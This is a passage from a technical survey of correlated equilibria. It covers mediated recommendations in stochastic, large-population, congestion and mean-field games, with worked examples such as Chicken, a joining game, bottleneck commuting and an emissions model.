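For the other direction, the device has to carry out a given plan without seeing what the players do. In each round it therefore sends every player a list with one recommendation for each possible history. The players know the real history, so they use the entry that matches it. The device also tells everyone what it recommended in the previous round, which lets the players detect whether someone disobeyed. If someone did, the others start the punishment, using secret lists from the device to correlate their actions.

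The first half of this argument hardly depends on what the mediator does, since it only requires that players move simultaneously, see all past play and keep their own coin tosses private. *Characterization of correlated equilibria in stochastic games* (Solan, 2001) therefore concludes that letting the device observe play or receive private messages adds nothing. Reports mattered in the earlier two-road example because one player knew something the others did not, whereas here everybody already sees the state and the actions.

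One of Solan's examples has just two stages. Player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left, centre or right.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | go to stage 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −4 |

In stage 2, player 2 alone chooses between (3, −1) and (0, −2). If the mediator can speak only before play, the only correlated equilibrium payoff is (1, 0), the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

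Now suppose that the device always tells player 2 to play left, and tells player 1 to play top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4. If play reaches stage 2, the device reveals to player 2 what it told player 1. Player 2 chooses (3, −1) if player 1 obeyed and (0, −2) otherwise. Player 1 gets 1 by obeying "top" and 0 by disobeying, and gets 3 by obeying "bottom" and 1 by disobeying. Player 2 expects 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 1 = 1/2 from left, the same from right, and 0 from centre. So both players obey, and their expected payoffs are 1.5 and 0.5, which are higher than they would get without the device.

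The device must wait before revealing player 1's instruction, because if player 2 knew that player 1 was about to play top, player 2 would switch to right and get 2. The threat is not very credible, because player 2 loses an extra 1 by carrying it out. Solan's theorem allows such threats because it is about Nash equilibria of the game with the device. With four or more players and finitely many actions, the players can replace the device by talking privately before each round, using an extension of Bárány's protocol.

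Players rarely know each other's time preferences exactly, which Neyman gives as another reason to use a correlation device. He proved that if players receive signals at every stage, every finite stochastic game has approximate equilibria that change only gradually as those preferences change. Each one also remains an approximate equilibrium for all sufficiently similar preferences. The construction blends neighbouring equilibria, which a mediator can do by privately drawing one of them. It isn't available without some form of correlation, because an average of two Nash equilibria is generally not a Nash equilibrium.

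### When a public signal is enough

Solan and Vieille's device sends private signals, but a public signal is enough in some classes of games. In a *positive recursive* game, players get nothing until they reach an absorbing state, where all payoffs are positive. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) reports a companion result that every such game has a long-run equilibrium payoff if the players see a public random signal. The paper's own result holds without a signal, but only for some of the absorbing games in this class.

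The game itself may also provide public randomness. In a *stopping game*, the payoffs depend on who stops first and when, and can vary with information that arrives over time. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) proves that these games have approximate equilibria for any number of players, provided that the future information is always rich enough. A fair coin tossed publicly every round is enough, because the players can use the next block of tosses as a public lottery instead of a separate device. But if the chance of heads halves every round, there is a positive probability that no more heads will ever appear, so the players cannot rely on the coin.

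Simon and colleagues proved that approximate equilibria exist without this condition when there are three players, but they don't know whether this holds for four. Their results are for games with separate rounds. In continuous time, even a three-player stopping game can lack an approximate equilibrium.

### Infinitely many states

Many economic models have a continuous state, such as a stock of capital or fish. Discounted games with such a state may have no stationary Nash equilibrium, but adding a public signal can give them one.

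Andrzej Nowak and T. E. S. Raghavan proved in 1992 that a stationary equilibrium with public signals exists under fairly general conditions. Payoffs must be bounded and vary continuously with the actions, and each player's action set must be compact. The most important condition is that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions and all have densities with respect to one fixed probability distribution over states. The density requirement rules out, for example, a transition that moves the game to a particular point in a continuum, with a different point for each current state.

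To see why a signal helps, suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and that in every state the players could play either of two equilibria, A and B. Take a sequence of stationary plans that alternate between A and B on thinner and thinner strips of the interval. Because the transition has a density, today's players care about tomorrow only through an average over states. As the strips get thinner, these averages approach those of a plan in which the players play A half the time and B half the time in *every* state. The usual existence proofs take limits of this sort, and they fail because the players generally cannot carry out the limiting plan by randomising independently, though they can with a public coin.

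In 2013 Yehuda Levy published two examples of discounted games without a stationary Nash equilibrium. Both have a continuum of states but finitely many players and actions. In the first, the current state and actions fully determine the next state. That game lacks even approximate stationary equilibria, but it violates Nowak and Raghavan's density condition on transitions. The second was meant to satisfy the condition, but Andrew McLennan found an error in it. In 2015 he and Levy published a correction with a new example by Levy that satisfies the condition and has no stationary Nash equilibrium. So a game that meets the condition can have a stationary equilibrium with public signals but none without them.

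### Stationary plans are hard to compute

A stationary plan for a finite game is easy to write down, since it needs only one distribution over action profiles for each state, but finding one that is an equilibrium can be hard. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2023 that computing even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of a discounted game is PPAD-hard, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. A CCE of a one-shot game is easy to find by linear programming.

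The hard games in that proof have two players who take turns. Only one player's action matters in each state, so there is nothing to correlate, and any stationary CCE yields a Nash equilibrium. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) found that the problem is still PPAD-complete when both players affect the payoffs, which leaves room for correlation, but only one controls the transitions. This holds even with two actions per player and a fixed discount factor.

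Both proofs start with a circuit of logic gates and build a game that simulates it. The probability of an action in one state encodes a 0 or a 1, and the players' incentives can make the probability in another state encode the opposite value, for example. A stationary plan uses the same probabilities on every visit to a state, so the circuit can contain loops, and an equilibrium must give values consistent with every gate.

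If the plan can change over time, we can avoid circular dependence by working backwards from a distant last round, so that each round's plan depends only on later ones. Discounting makes whatever happens after the last round unimportant. This gives one approximate equilibrium, though it may be a poor one. Alternatively, the mediator can make one draw at the start that links behaviour in different states. Farina and colleagues point out that when one player controls the transitions, players can efficiently learn a CCE of this kind by keeping their external regret low. The problem becomes hard when the mediator must make a fresh draw each time play visits a state, using a rule that never changes.

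### Computing sets of achievable values

In *Value-Set Iteration*, Gan and Majumdar (2025) look for the equilibrium of a discounted game that is best for a mediator with its own objective. The mediator recommends one action at a time, and everyone sees what the players did after each round. The best plan generally needs memory, because the mediator's recommendations must depend on whether players have obeyed as well as on the current state. For example, a stationary plan cannot reproduce tit-for-tat.

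The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so nobody can write down the whole plan. Gan and Majumdar instead record, for each state s, the set V(s) of payoff lists that the players and the mediator could achieve from there. A list v belongs to the updated set for s if the mediator can find two things:

- a distribution p over action profiles for the current round;
- a promise w(a, b, s′) from V(s′) for each recommended profile a, each profile b that the players might actually choose, and each next state s′.

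The promises must account for the list, so that

v = Σ p(a) [r(s, a) + δ Σ q(s′ | s, a) w(a, a, s′)],

where δ is the discount factor. They must also make players obey. For each recommendation aᵢ and alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(a) [rᵢ(s, a) + δ Σ q(s′ | s, a) wᵢ(a, a, s′)] ≥ Σ p(a) [rᵢ(s, a′) + δ Σ q(s′ | s, a′) wᵢ(a, a′, s′)],

where the outer sums run over the profiles that contain aᵢ, and a′ is the same profile with bᵢ in place of aᵢ. This is the usual obedience condition with promised future payoffs added to today's. The algorithm starts with sets large enough to contain every conceivable payoff and repeats the update. The sets shrink towards exactly those payoffs that an equilibrium can achieve.

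A small game, similar to one of Gan and Majumdar's, shows why the starting point of the calculation matters. Two players get 1 each when both cooperate, and the game then continues. If either defects, the game ends. A lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1, while mutual defection gives both 0. Suppose the discount factor δ is 2/3. No player can get more than 2/(1 − 2/3) = 6, so we start by assuming that a future worth 6 to each is possible. Cooperating today is then worth 1 + 2/3 × 6 = 5, which becomes the new upper limit. Further updates lower the limit to 4.33, then 3.89, and eventually towards 3, which is what each player gets if both cooperate forever. But if we start by assuming that the future is worth 0, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and defecting against a cooperator is worth 2. Both players therefore defect, and the calculation stays at 0. Cutting the game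 off at a last round has the same effect, however distant that round is.

In practice the algorithm stores the sets on a grid and stops when they no longer change. It finds a plan whose value to the mediator is within ε of the best exact equilibrium, and players can gain at most a small amount η by disobeying. For n players, the running time is polynomial in the number of states, the number of action profiles and (1/ξ)ⁿ⁺¹, where ξ = (1 − δ) × min(ε, η/2) is the grid spacing, so the method is efficient only for a few players. If δ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, on a scale where total payoffs can differ by at most 1, the spacing is 0.005. The grid then has about 200³ = 8 million points per state for two players and a mediator, and 1.6 billion with a third player. Gan and Majumdar also give a version that is polynomial in the number of players when only a few of them act in each state.

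Some slack in the obedience conditions is unavoidable. In one example, the best plan gives the mediator a value of 1/2 but requires irrational probabilities, and every plan with rational probabilities gives −1/2. Without the slack, it is also NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the best value.

To run the plan, the mediator only has to remember the payoffs it has currently promised. In each round it solves a linear program to find that round's recommendations and the next promises, then moves to the promise that matches what the players did. Memory makes the best plan easier to compute as well as better, since finding a nearly optimal stationary plan is NP-hard even in a three-round game with two players, at most four actions each, and some slack in the obedience conditions.

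### When players see the whole plan first

Gan and Majumdar's mediator hides future recommendations. If players instead see their complete plans before the game, as in a normal-form correlated equilibrium, even a game with a fixed last round is difficult to solve. Backward induction normally solves the last round, replaces it with its average payoff and moves one round back. This fails here because a player who has read the plan knows when the next round's payoff will be below its average, as in the earlier example where player 1 can stop for 1.25.

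Anagnostides and colleagues fix the method with a *constant-expectation correlated equilibrium*, in which a player expects the same payoff from obeying every recommendation they might receive. Every Nash equilibrium has this property, because a player who randomises is indifferent among the actions they use. Some other correlated equilibria have it too. For example, if two drivers only need to keep to the same side of the road, a coin toss that sends both left or both right gives each driver the same payoff whichever way it lands.

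In Chicken, however, only the three Nash equilibria meet this requirement, so the mediator adds nothing. In any correlated equilibrium, a driver told to dare expects a payoff of at least 2, because the other driver is then at least as likely to yield as to dare. A driver told to yield expects at most 2. If a driver might be told either, the two expectations can be equal only if both are exactly 2, which leads to the half-and-half mixed equilibrium. The only other possibilities are the two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other yields.

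The repaired backward induction works as follows:

1. For each state in the last round, find a constant-expectation equilibrium and record what it is worth to each player.
2. Move back one round. Add the recorded values of the possible next states to the current payoffs, and find a constant-expectation equilibrium of the resulting one-shot game.
3. When every round is done, draw the recommendations independently for each state and give each player their complete plan.

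A player who reads the plan learns what to do in each state, but each state is still worth the recorded amount, whatever the plan recommends there, so reading the plan gives the player no reason to steer towards some states and away from others. Independence across states matters because otherwise a recommendation for one state could reveal what the other players will do in another.

The advantage over Nash equilibrium is computational. The algorithm tries a grid of constant values for each player, and for each combination it uses a linear program to look for a correlated equilibrium whose expected payoffs are close to those values. Some combination must work, because a Nash equilibrium exists. In the resulting equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by disobeying, even after reading their whole plan. With S states in total, H rounds, n players and at most A actions each, the running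 time is S(AH/ε)^O(n), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of digits in the payoffs.

Like value-set iteration, this is practical only for a few players. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that with many players the problem is PPAD-hard if the mediator must draw its recommendations independently across states. They leave open whether it is still hard if the mediator can correlate them across states.

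### Learning without a coordinator

These algorithms need someone who knows the whole game. In *V-learning*, which Chi Jin and colleagues developed, players instead learn by repeatedly playing a game with a fixed number of rounds. Each player sees the state and their own actions and payoffs, and runs a separate low-regret procedure for every state and round. The method finds an approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. The number of plays it needs depends on the largest number of actions any player has, not on the number of action profiles. If ten players have ten actions each, the largest number of actions is 10, while the number of action profiles is ten billion.

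The resulting plan is usually neither stationary nor a simple rule for each round, because its recommendations can depend on earlier play. The guarantee assumes that players learn their recommendations only as the game goes on. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that players who could read their whole plan in advance might not obey it. Their algorithm solves this problem but is not decentralised.

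## Recommendations to a large population choosing once

In most of the games so far, a player could change the others' payoffs a lot by changing one action, but one driver among a million cannot. Economists often model such a population as a *continuum* of players, in which no one person affects the total.

Suppose each driver's payoff depends only on their own action and on θ, the share of the population that dares. If a mediator pairs up a million drivers and tells one in each pair to dare, θ is exactly 50%. If every driver tosses a coin instead, θ will almost always be within about a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. The correlation within pairs averages out across the population, so it has almost no effect on anyone's payoff. Correlation can matter only if θ itself is random, so the mediator first draws θ and then picks at random who should dare.

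### What a recommendation reveals about everyone else

A driver is more likely to be told to dare when many drivers are told to dare. Suppose the mediator sets θ, the share of drivers told to dare, to either 20% or 80% with equal probability. A driver who hears "dare" is four times as likely to be in the 80% case as in the 20% case, and so expects 68% of the population to dare. A driver who hears "yield" expects 32% to dare.

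In Chicken, this is the wrong way round. If each driver meets a random member of the population, daring pays 4 − 4θ and yielding pays 3 − 2θ, so daring is better by 1 − 2θ. The probability of hearing "dare" is θ, so the two obedience conditions are:

- for drivers told to dare: E[θ(1 − 2θ)] ≥ 0
- for drivers told to yield: E[(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)] ≤ 0

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives −E[(1 − 2θ)²]. The conditions require this difference to be at least zero, but a square is never negative, so θ must equal 1/2 with probability 1. Each driver's expected payoff is then 2, as in the mixed equilibrium, and a mediator cannot achieve the 8/3 it could give each of two drivers.

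The plan for two drivers worked because hearing "yield" made it more likely that the other driver would dare. Three drivers cannot all do the opposite of one another, as two can. If they meet in random pairs, the mediator can still tell exactly one of them to dare. Every pair then follows the original three-way plan, and the average is 8/3. The best average falls to 2.4 with four drivers and to about 2.02 with 101.

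Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I*, reached the same conclusion about Chicken from a different starting point. They considered two identical players who each make their own measurement of something hidden, such as tomorrow's weather, and interpret it in the same way. The players' choices are independent given the hidden variable, as they would be if the players came from a large pool. Stein and colleagues proved that such signals achieve only mixtures of the symmetric Nash equilibria in any symmetric two-player game with two actions, but can do better when there are more actions.

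The mediator can also do better in Chicken if the population has two recognisable groups, like the owners and intruders in the earlier convention. If Row drivers meet only Column drivers, the mediator can make a single draw from the three-way plan and tell every Row driver Row's part and every Column driver Column's part. Each driver faces the same odds as in the two-player game, so everyone obeys and averages 8/3. But each group must now keep its recommendation secret from the other, even though half the population knows it.

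### A game in which correlation helps everyone

In Chicken, the advantage of daring falls in a straight line as θ rises. Rudov and colleagues study games where the advantage can rise and then fall. In their example, each person can stay out for a payoff of 0 or join for a payoff of

f(θ) = 8θ(1 − θ) − 1,

where θ is now the share who join. Joining is worthwhile only if between about 15% and 85% of people join. A protest might be like this if a small one fails and a large one succeeds without you.

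When the population is large, every Nash equilibrium of this game gives a payoff close to 0, because more people would join if joining gave clearly more than 0, and some would leave if it gave clearly less. Public signals can only mix these equilibria, so the payoff with them is also close to 0.

Suppose that with probability 0.77 the mediator tells a randomly chosen 65% of people to join, and otherwise tells everyone to stay out. Anyone told to join knows that θ is 65% and expects a payoff of about 0.83. Someone told to stay out thinks there is a 55% chance that the others are joining, in which case joining would pay 0.83, and a 45% chance that nobody is, in which case it would pay −1. Joining would therefore pay 0 on average, so they have no reason to disobey. Each person's average payoff under the plan is about 0.41.

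The days on which nobody joins are wasteful, but they stop the people left out on other days from joining. *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021) gives an example with the same structure, the El Farol bar, taken from earlier work. Staying at home costs 1, while going to the bar costs nothing when half the population goes and 2 when the bar is empty. Every Nash equilibrium costs each person 1. If the mediator sends half the population on two days out of three and nobody on the third, the average cost is 2/3.

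### Finding the best plan with a picture

Rudov and colleagues find the best plan using a curve that plots, for each θ, the population's average payoff, θf(θ), horizontally and the temptation of those left out, (1 − θ)f(θ), vertically. A plan that draws θ at random corresponds to a weighted average of points on the curve, so the possible plans fill the curve's convex hull. People told to stay out obey if the plan's point is on or below the horizontal axis. People told to join obey if the average payoff is not negative, which is always true of the best plan. The best plan is therefore the rightmost of the hull's points on or below the horizontal axis.

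In the example, the curve starts at (0, −1), where nobody joins. The table shows the results of mixing this point with one other value of θ, which the mediator uses as often as obedience allows.

| Share who join | Average payoff at that share | Temptation | Highest probability | Average under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.38 | 73% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 73% | 0.40 |
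| 65% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 78% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.13 | 89% | 0.33 |

If the mediator could enforce its instructions, it would have about 60% of people join every time, for an average of 0.55. Because it can't, it does better with a slightly larger share. At 65%, fewer people are left out and they would gain less by joining, so the mediator can use that share more often.

The same picture shows why Chicken offers no gain. If we plot θ(1 − 2θ) on the horizontal axis and (1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) on the vertical axis, the vertical coordinate exceeds the horizontal one by (1 − 2θ)², so the curve lies above the diagonal except at θ = 1/2, where it touches the origin. Obedience requires a point with a horizontal coordinate of at least zero and a vertical coordinate of at most zero, and only the origin qualifies.

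To run these plans, a mediator draws a hidden state and sends each person an independent random message whose odds depend on that state, so it needs no list of who should do what. In a large population, the share of people who hear "join" will be very close to the intended θ. De Finetti's theorem implies that this method covers every plan for an infinite population whose members are interchangeable. Rudov and colleagues show that with m actions, the mediator needs at most m(m − 1) + 1 hidden states to maximise a linear objective. That is three states for two actions, though the example needs only two states. In a finite population, the mediator replaces each state with an urn containing one labelled ball per person, and people draw without replacement.

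### Traffic

A navigation app acts as a mediator when it sends private recommendations to large numbers of drivers, but in the standard model of traffic, such a mediator cannot help.

Suppose drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow road that takes 120y minutes when a share y of drivers use it. A *Wardrop equilibrium*, the version of Nash equilibrium for a continuum of players, is a split in which nobody could save time by switching. In equilibrium here, half the drivers take each road and every trip takes 60 minutes. If only a quarter took the narrow road, the average trip would take 52.5 minutes, but drivers on the wide road would want to switch.

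Random recommendations don't solve this. A single driver who ignores the mediator and tosses a coin to choose a road saves 120(y − 1/2)² minutes compared with the average driver who obeys. This saving is positive whenever y differs from 1/2, so the mediator cannot vary y at all. The driver can toss the coin without hearing a recommendation, so even a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), where drivers commit in advance, achieves nothing more.

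Koessler and colleagues proved this for every continuum game with a *convex potential*, a bowl-shaped function whose slope in the direction of each action is the cost of that action. With time measured in hours, 1 − y + y² is such a function for the example, and its lowest point is at y = 1/2. Every CCE is then a mixture of Wardrop equilibria, which all have the same costs. Any road network has a convex potential if delays never fall when traffic rises and all drivers experience them alike.

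The theorem need not apply when groups of drivers have different costs. Koessler and colleagues' preprint gives an example with the same two roads and a second group that always takes the narrow one. The mediator sends the whole first group to a randomly chosen road, which is meant to halve the second group's average cost. But this plan violates the obedience conditions, because drivers told to take the wide road know the rest of their group is there too and the narrow road would cost them nothing. The two groups playing Chicken are a sounder example of how a mediator can use differences between groups.

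The theorem also assumes that drivers know how delays depend on traffic. If only the mediator knows about an accident, its recommendations are useful because they give drivers information about it.

In *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) studied congestion games with any number of players in which delays rise linearly. They proved that the total delay in the best Nash equilibrium is at most 1.6 times the optimum, so a mediator can cut that delay by at most 37.5%. In the worst games, even the best correlated equilibrium has a total delay about 1.58 times the optimum. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) concludes from these figures that correlation lowers total delay by a factor of at most 1.015, roughly 1.6 divided by 1.58. That does not follow, because the two worst cases can come from different games.

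### How large a population has to be

Koessler and colleagues also checked that the continuum is a fair model of large finite populations. If each player's weight shrinks to zero as the population grows, any limit of correlated equilibrium outcomes is a correlated equilibrium outcome of the continuum. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium of the continuum is the limit of plans for finite populations in which the gain from disobeying shrinks to zero as the population grows.

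These results hold in the limit, but they can be good approximations for quite small groups. In Rudov and colleagues' joining game with 1,000 people, a mediator can recommend with probability 0.772 that 646 of them join, and otherwise that nobody does. Nobody can gain even slightly by disobeying, and the average payoff is 0.4137, compared with 0.4142 in the continuum. With 20 people, recommending that 13 join with probability 0.72, and otherwise that nobody does, still gives an average payoff of about 0.385. In a population of n, no Nash equilibrium of this game gives anyone more than 8/n, which is 0.008 with 1,000 people.

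Hidden states with independent messages also approximate the behaviour of small groups well. In a symmetric correlated equilibrium with n players and m actions, such messages can reproduce the joint behaviour of any k players to within 2mk/n in the probability of every event. For two people out of 1,000 with two actions each, the error is at most 0.8 percentage points. For groups of 250 or more in the same population, the bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative.

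A large population is not enough, however, if one person can still do a lot of damage. In *Strategic Departure Decisions and Correlation in Dynamic Congestion Games*, Rivera, Scarsini and Tomala describe four commuters who must pass a bottleneck that lets one person through per period. Leaving k periods before the deadline costs k, and arriving late costs 20. Those who leave earlier go first, and ties are broken at random.

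The cheapest arrangement is for the commuters to leave 4, 3, 2 and 1 periods early, for a total cost of 10. But the first commuter could safely leave one period later, because the delay would pass down the queue and make the last commuter late. The best Nash equilibrium has a total cost of 13. A mediator can instead assign the commuters at random to the places in one of three schedules:

| Probability | Periods early | Total cost |
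|---|---|---|
| 59% | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 |
| 21% | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 11 |
| 20% | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 13 |

The average total is 10.81. A commuter told to leave 4 periods early would save 1 by leaving 3 periods early. But there is a 20% chance that all the others are leaving then, in which case one of the four will be late. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 1/4 × 20 = 1, which cancels the saving.

*Efficiency of Correlation in a Bottleneck Game*, a paper on the same model, shows that a mediator can get close to the lowest possible total cost when the penalty for lateness is large enough. Nash equilibria do not improve in the same way. With 100 commuters and a large penalty, the best Nash equilibrium has a total cost of 9,901, compared with a lowest possible total of 5,050. The continuum results do not apply here because one extra person at the wrong time can make somebody miss the deadline, and the penalty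 is large relative to the number of commuters. Rivera and colleagues point out that a road authority could create such a penalty with a toll on late arrivals, which nobody would pay if everyone followed the recommendations.

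## Correlated equilibria in mean-field games

In the joining game, everybody acted once, and the mediator chose only what share of people should join. If people act repeatedly, the share follows a path over time, and today's choices affect everybody's situation tomorrow. *Mean-field games* model very large populations of this kind. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced them in the mid-2000s, as did Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, working independently.

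### The ordinary solution

The players are all alike, so it is enough to follow one of them, the *representative player*. At time t this player has a *state* X(t), such as a position or a stock of goods, and chooses a *control*, or action, a(t). The distribution of the whole population over the states is μ(t). In the discrete-time model of Campi and Fischer (2020), in *Correlated equilibria and mean field games*, the player's next state is

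X(t + 1) = Ψ(t, X(t), μ(t), a(t), ξ(t + 1)),

where ξ is a random shock that strikes each player independently. The player wants to minimise the expected total cost

E[Σ f(t, X(t), μ(t), a(t)) + F(X(T), μ(T))],

where the sum runs over the periods before the final time T. A strategy says what to do at each time in each state.

One player among infinitely many cannot change the population's distribution, and so takes its path μ(0), …, μ(T) as given. An ordinary solution, the mean-field counterpart of a Nash equilibrium, consists of a strategy that is optimal given the path and a path that results if everybody uses that strategy. It is a fixed point because the best strategy for the path produces the same path again.

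Campi and Fischer's example, with costs turned into payoffs, has two periods. Half the population starts on the left and half on the right. In each period a person can rest, which makes them equally likely to end up on either side, or hold, which lowers their payoff by 0.05 and keeps them where they are with probability 3/4. After each period everyone receives the fraction of the population on their own side minus the fraction on the other side. If 60% of people are on the right, for instance, those on the right get 0.2 and those on the left get −0.2.

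Everybody resting is an ordinary solution, because the sides stay equal and holding would waste money. In another ordinary solution, everybody holds when on the right and rests when on the left. The right then has 62.5% of the population after the first period and 65.6% after the second. Someone on the right who holds in the second period raises their chance of ending there from 1/2 to 3/4. Ending on the right rather than the left is worth twice the right's lead, or 0.625, so holding gains about 0.16 and costs 0.05. Holding is worthwhile in the first period too. The mirror image of this solution is also an ordinary solution.

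### When the population's path is random

The path in each of these solutions is certain. Campi and Fischer allow it to be random by defining a *correlated flow*, which is a random strategy paired with a random path. The mediator draws both before play from a distribution that everyone knows, then privately tells each player a strategy but not the path. A correlated flow is a *correlated solution* if it meets two conditions:

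- *Optimality:* no rule for replacing the recommended strategies with others would lower the player's expected cost, given what each recommendation reveals about the path.
- *Consistency:* at every time t, μ(t) = P(X(t) ∈ · | μ), where X is the state of a player who obeys.

The second condition ensures that the population follows the mediator's intended path. When the mediator draws a path with 60% of people on the right at some time, an obedient player must have a 60% chance of being on the right at that time. In the one-shot joining game, this would mean that when the mediator wants 65% of people to join, each person hears "join" with probability 65%. The μ after the conditioning bar is the whole path, including its future, because the mediator plans all of it in advance.

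Each player hears a complete strategy before play begins, so this is the mean-field version of a normal-form correlated equilibrium.

In the two-sided game, suppose the mediator picks one of four paths with equal probability. Whichever path it picks, it tells a random half of the population to rest throughout and gives the other half the instruction in the table.

| Path | On the right after period 1 | On the right after period 2 | Instruction to half the people |
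|---|---|---|---|
| Right, lasting | 56.25% | 57.8% | Hold whenever on the right |
| Right, brief | 56.25% | 50% | Hold on the right in period 1 only |
| Left, lasting | 43.75% | 42.2% | Hold whenever on the left |
| Left, brief | 43.75% | 50% | Hold on the left in period 1 only |

A player told to hold can infer the path. On the first path, the right leads by 0.125 after period 1 and by 0.156 after period 2. Holding on the right therefore gains at least 0.0625 in the first period and 0.078 in the second, which is more than it costs. A player told to rest does not know which side will lead. The possible leads average to zero, so the player expects no gain from holding and rests.

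Each path is sustainable only because half the population doesn't know it. If the mediator announced "right, lasting" to everybody, the people it had told to rest would want to hold as well, and the path would no longer have 56.25% on the right. The solution is therefore not a coin toss among ordinary solutions. The path is random only because the mediator's draw links what the players intend to do. The players' shocks are independent and average out across the population. In mean-field games, a random path usually comes instead from *common noise*, a shock such as bad weather that moves many players' states at once.

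However, the plan gives each person an expected payoff of only about 0.008, compared with 0.10 when everybody gathers on the right. Campi and Fischer's example shows that correlated solutions go beyond mixtures of ordinary ones, but the players don't benefit from this as they do in, for instance, the joining game.

### From many players to infinitely many, and back

A definition for infinitely many players is useful only if it describes games with many. Campi and Fischer prove this in both directions.

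First, suppose each symmetric N-player game has a correlated equilibrium that treats the players alike, or an approximate one whose error shrinks to zero as N grows. Then any limit of the pair formed by player 1's recommendation and the path of the other players' distribution is a correlated solution.

The proof has to recover both optimality and consistency. For optimality, suppose player 1 disobeys. One person makes up at most 1/(N − 1) of the distribution that anyone else faces, so the others' states barely change. Those changes could affect further players in the next period, but because there are only finitely many periods, the total effect still vanishes as N grows. In the limit, player 1 faces the same random path whether or not they obey, so the obedience conditions of the finite games become the optimality condition. Consistency follows from symmetry. If players are interchangeable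 and all you know is that 60% of them are on the right, the probability that player 1 is on the right is 60%.

This also shows that correlated solutions exist. By Hart and Schmeidler's theorem, each finite game has a correlated equilibrium, and averaging it over all relabellings of the players makes it symmetric. A sequence of these symmetric equilibria always has at least one limit.

In the other direction, a mediator can use a correlated solution to run a finite game:

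1. Draw a path for the population.
2. Given the path, draw a strategy for each player independently, with the odds that the correlated solution assigns.
3. Tell each player their own strategy.

Campi and Fischer proved that the most any player can gain by disobeying shrinks to zero as N grows, though their theorem doesn't include a rate. In the two-sided game, step 2 is a coin toss for each person, and the plan is an exact correlated equilibrium with any number of players. The actual lead will differ from the intended one by chance, but payoffs are proportional to the lead among the other players, so these differences cancel out on average.

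Both theorems require the costs and transition probabilities to vary continuously with the population's distribution. That excludes games like the earlier bottleneck, where one extra commuter can make somebody late however many commuters there are. The players' starting states must also be independent.

Symmetry prevents the mediator from giving two groups of players separate, secret instructions, even if each player's group is made part of their state. The mediator in this model recommends strategies without regard to anyone's starting state, and each strategy covers every state. If the Row and Column drivers who play Chicken against each other were modelled this way, a Row driver would also see the instruction for Column drivers, and the plan that gave both groups 8/3 would no longer be an equilibrium. To keep each group's instructions secret from the other, the model would need more than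 one kind of player.

### Players who can watch the crowd

In Campi and Fischer's model, a player can react to their own state but not to what the population is doing. This assumption is especially strong for players who disobey the mediator, because they have good reason to observe the population.

In *Correlated equilibria for mean field games with progressive strategies*, Bonesini, Campi and Fischer (2022) let a deviator respond to everything that has happened so far, including the movements of the whole population, and randomise along the way. The mediator still recommends strategies that depend only on a player's own state. The paper proves that suitable correlated solutions of this stricter kind again give approximate correlated equilibria in large finite games. It also constructs an explicit example that satisfies the theorem's conditions and has a random path, so a solution can pass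 the stricter test without its path being deterministic.

In the two-sided game, suppose a person who heard "rest" is on the right after the first period and sees that 56.25% of the population is there too. The path must be one of the first two in the table, and both are equally likely, so the right's expected final lead is 0.078. Holding would gain this person about 0.039. Since holding costs 0.05, the person still rests, and the plan remains a solution even when people watch the crowd. If holding in the second period cost 0.03, the plan would be a correlated solution in the original sense, but not when people watch the crowd, because this person would hold.

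The mediator needs the brief paths to keep the resting half obedient, because they make the first period's news only half reliable. Without them, the early lead would reveal the final one, and holding would gain 0.078 instead of 0.039.

### Committing in continuous time

Many applications of mean-field games use continuous time, where the state follows a *stochastic differential equation* such as

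dX(t) = b(t, X(t), μ(t), λ(t)) dt + σ dW(t).

Here b is the drift, λ(t) is the control, and W is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. Correlated equilibrium is hard to work with here because a deviation can depend on the mediator's draw in complicated ways. Campi, Cannerozzi and Fischer (2024), in *Coarse correlated equilibria for continuous time mean field games*, say they do not yet know how to handle the resulting technical problems, so they study coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) instead. In a CCE, players who decline the plan do so before the draw, which makes their strategies independent of the population's path.

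Consistency stays the same, but optimality now requires only that no strategy chosen without knowing the draw does better than accepting. Campi and colleagues proved that every such solution gives approximate CCEs of the finite games, with an error that vanishes as the number of players grows. They also proved that a solution exists under a convexity condition, using a zero-sum game and a minimax theorem, as Hart and Schmeidler did. They note that some related games have a CCE but no ordinary solution.

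### An emissions game

The clearest evidence that mean-field CCEs can be worth having comes from a model of polluters. Campi, Cannerozzi and Cartellier (2023), in *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear quadratic mean field games*, found simple plans that do much better than the ordinary solution in payoffs and emission cuts. Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026), in *Optimal coarse correlated equilibria in mean field games*, restate the model with particular numbers, so that one can work out the size and source of the gain.

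Each polluter's state X(t) is its cumulative abatement, and it chooses the rate λ(t) at which to abate, so that dX = λ dt + dW. Write m(t) for the average abatement across the population. A polluter's payoff is

E ∫ [2m − m²/2 − λ²/2 − (X − m)²/2] dt,

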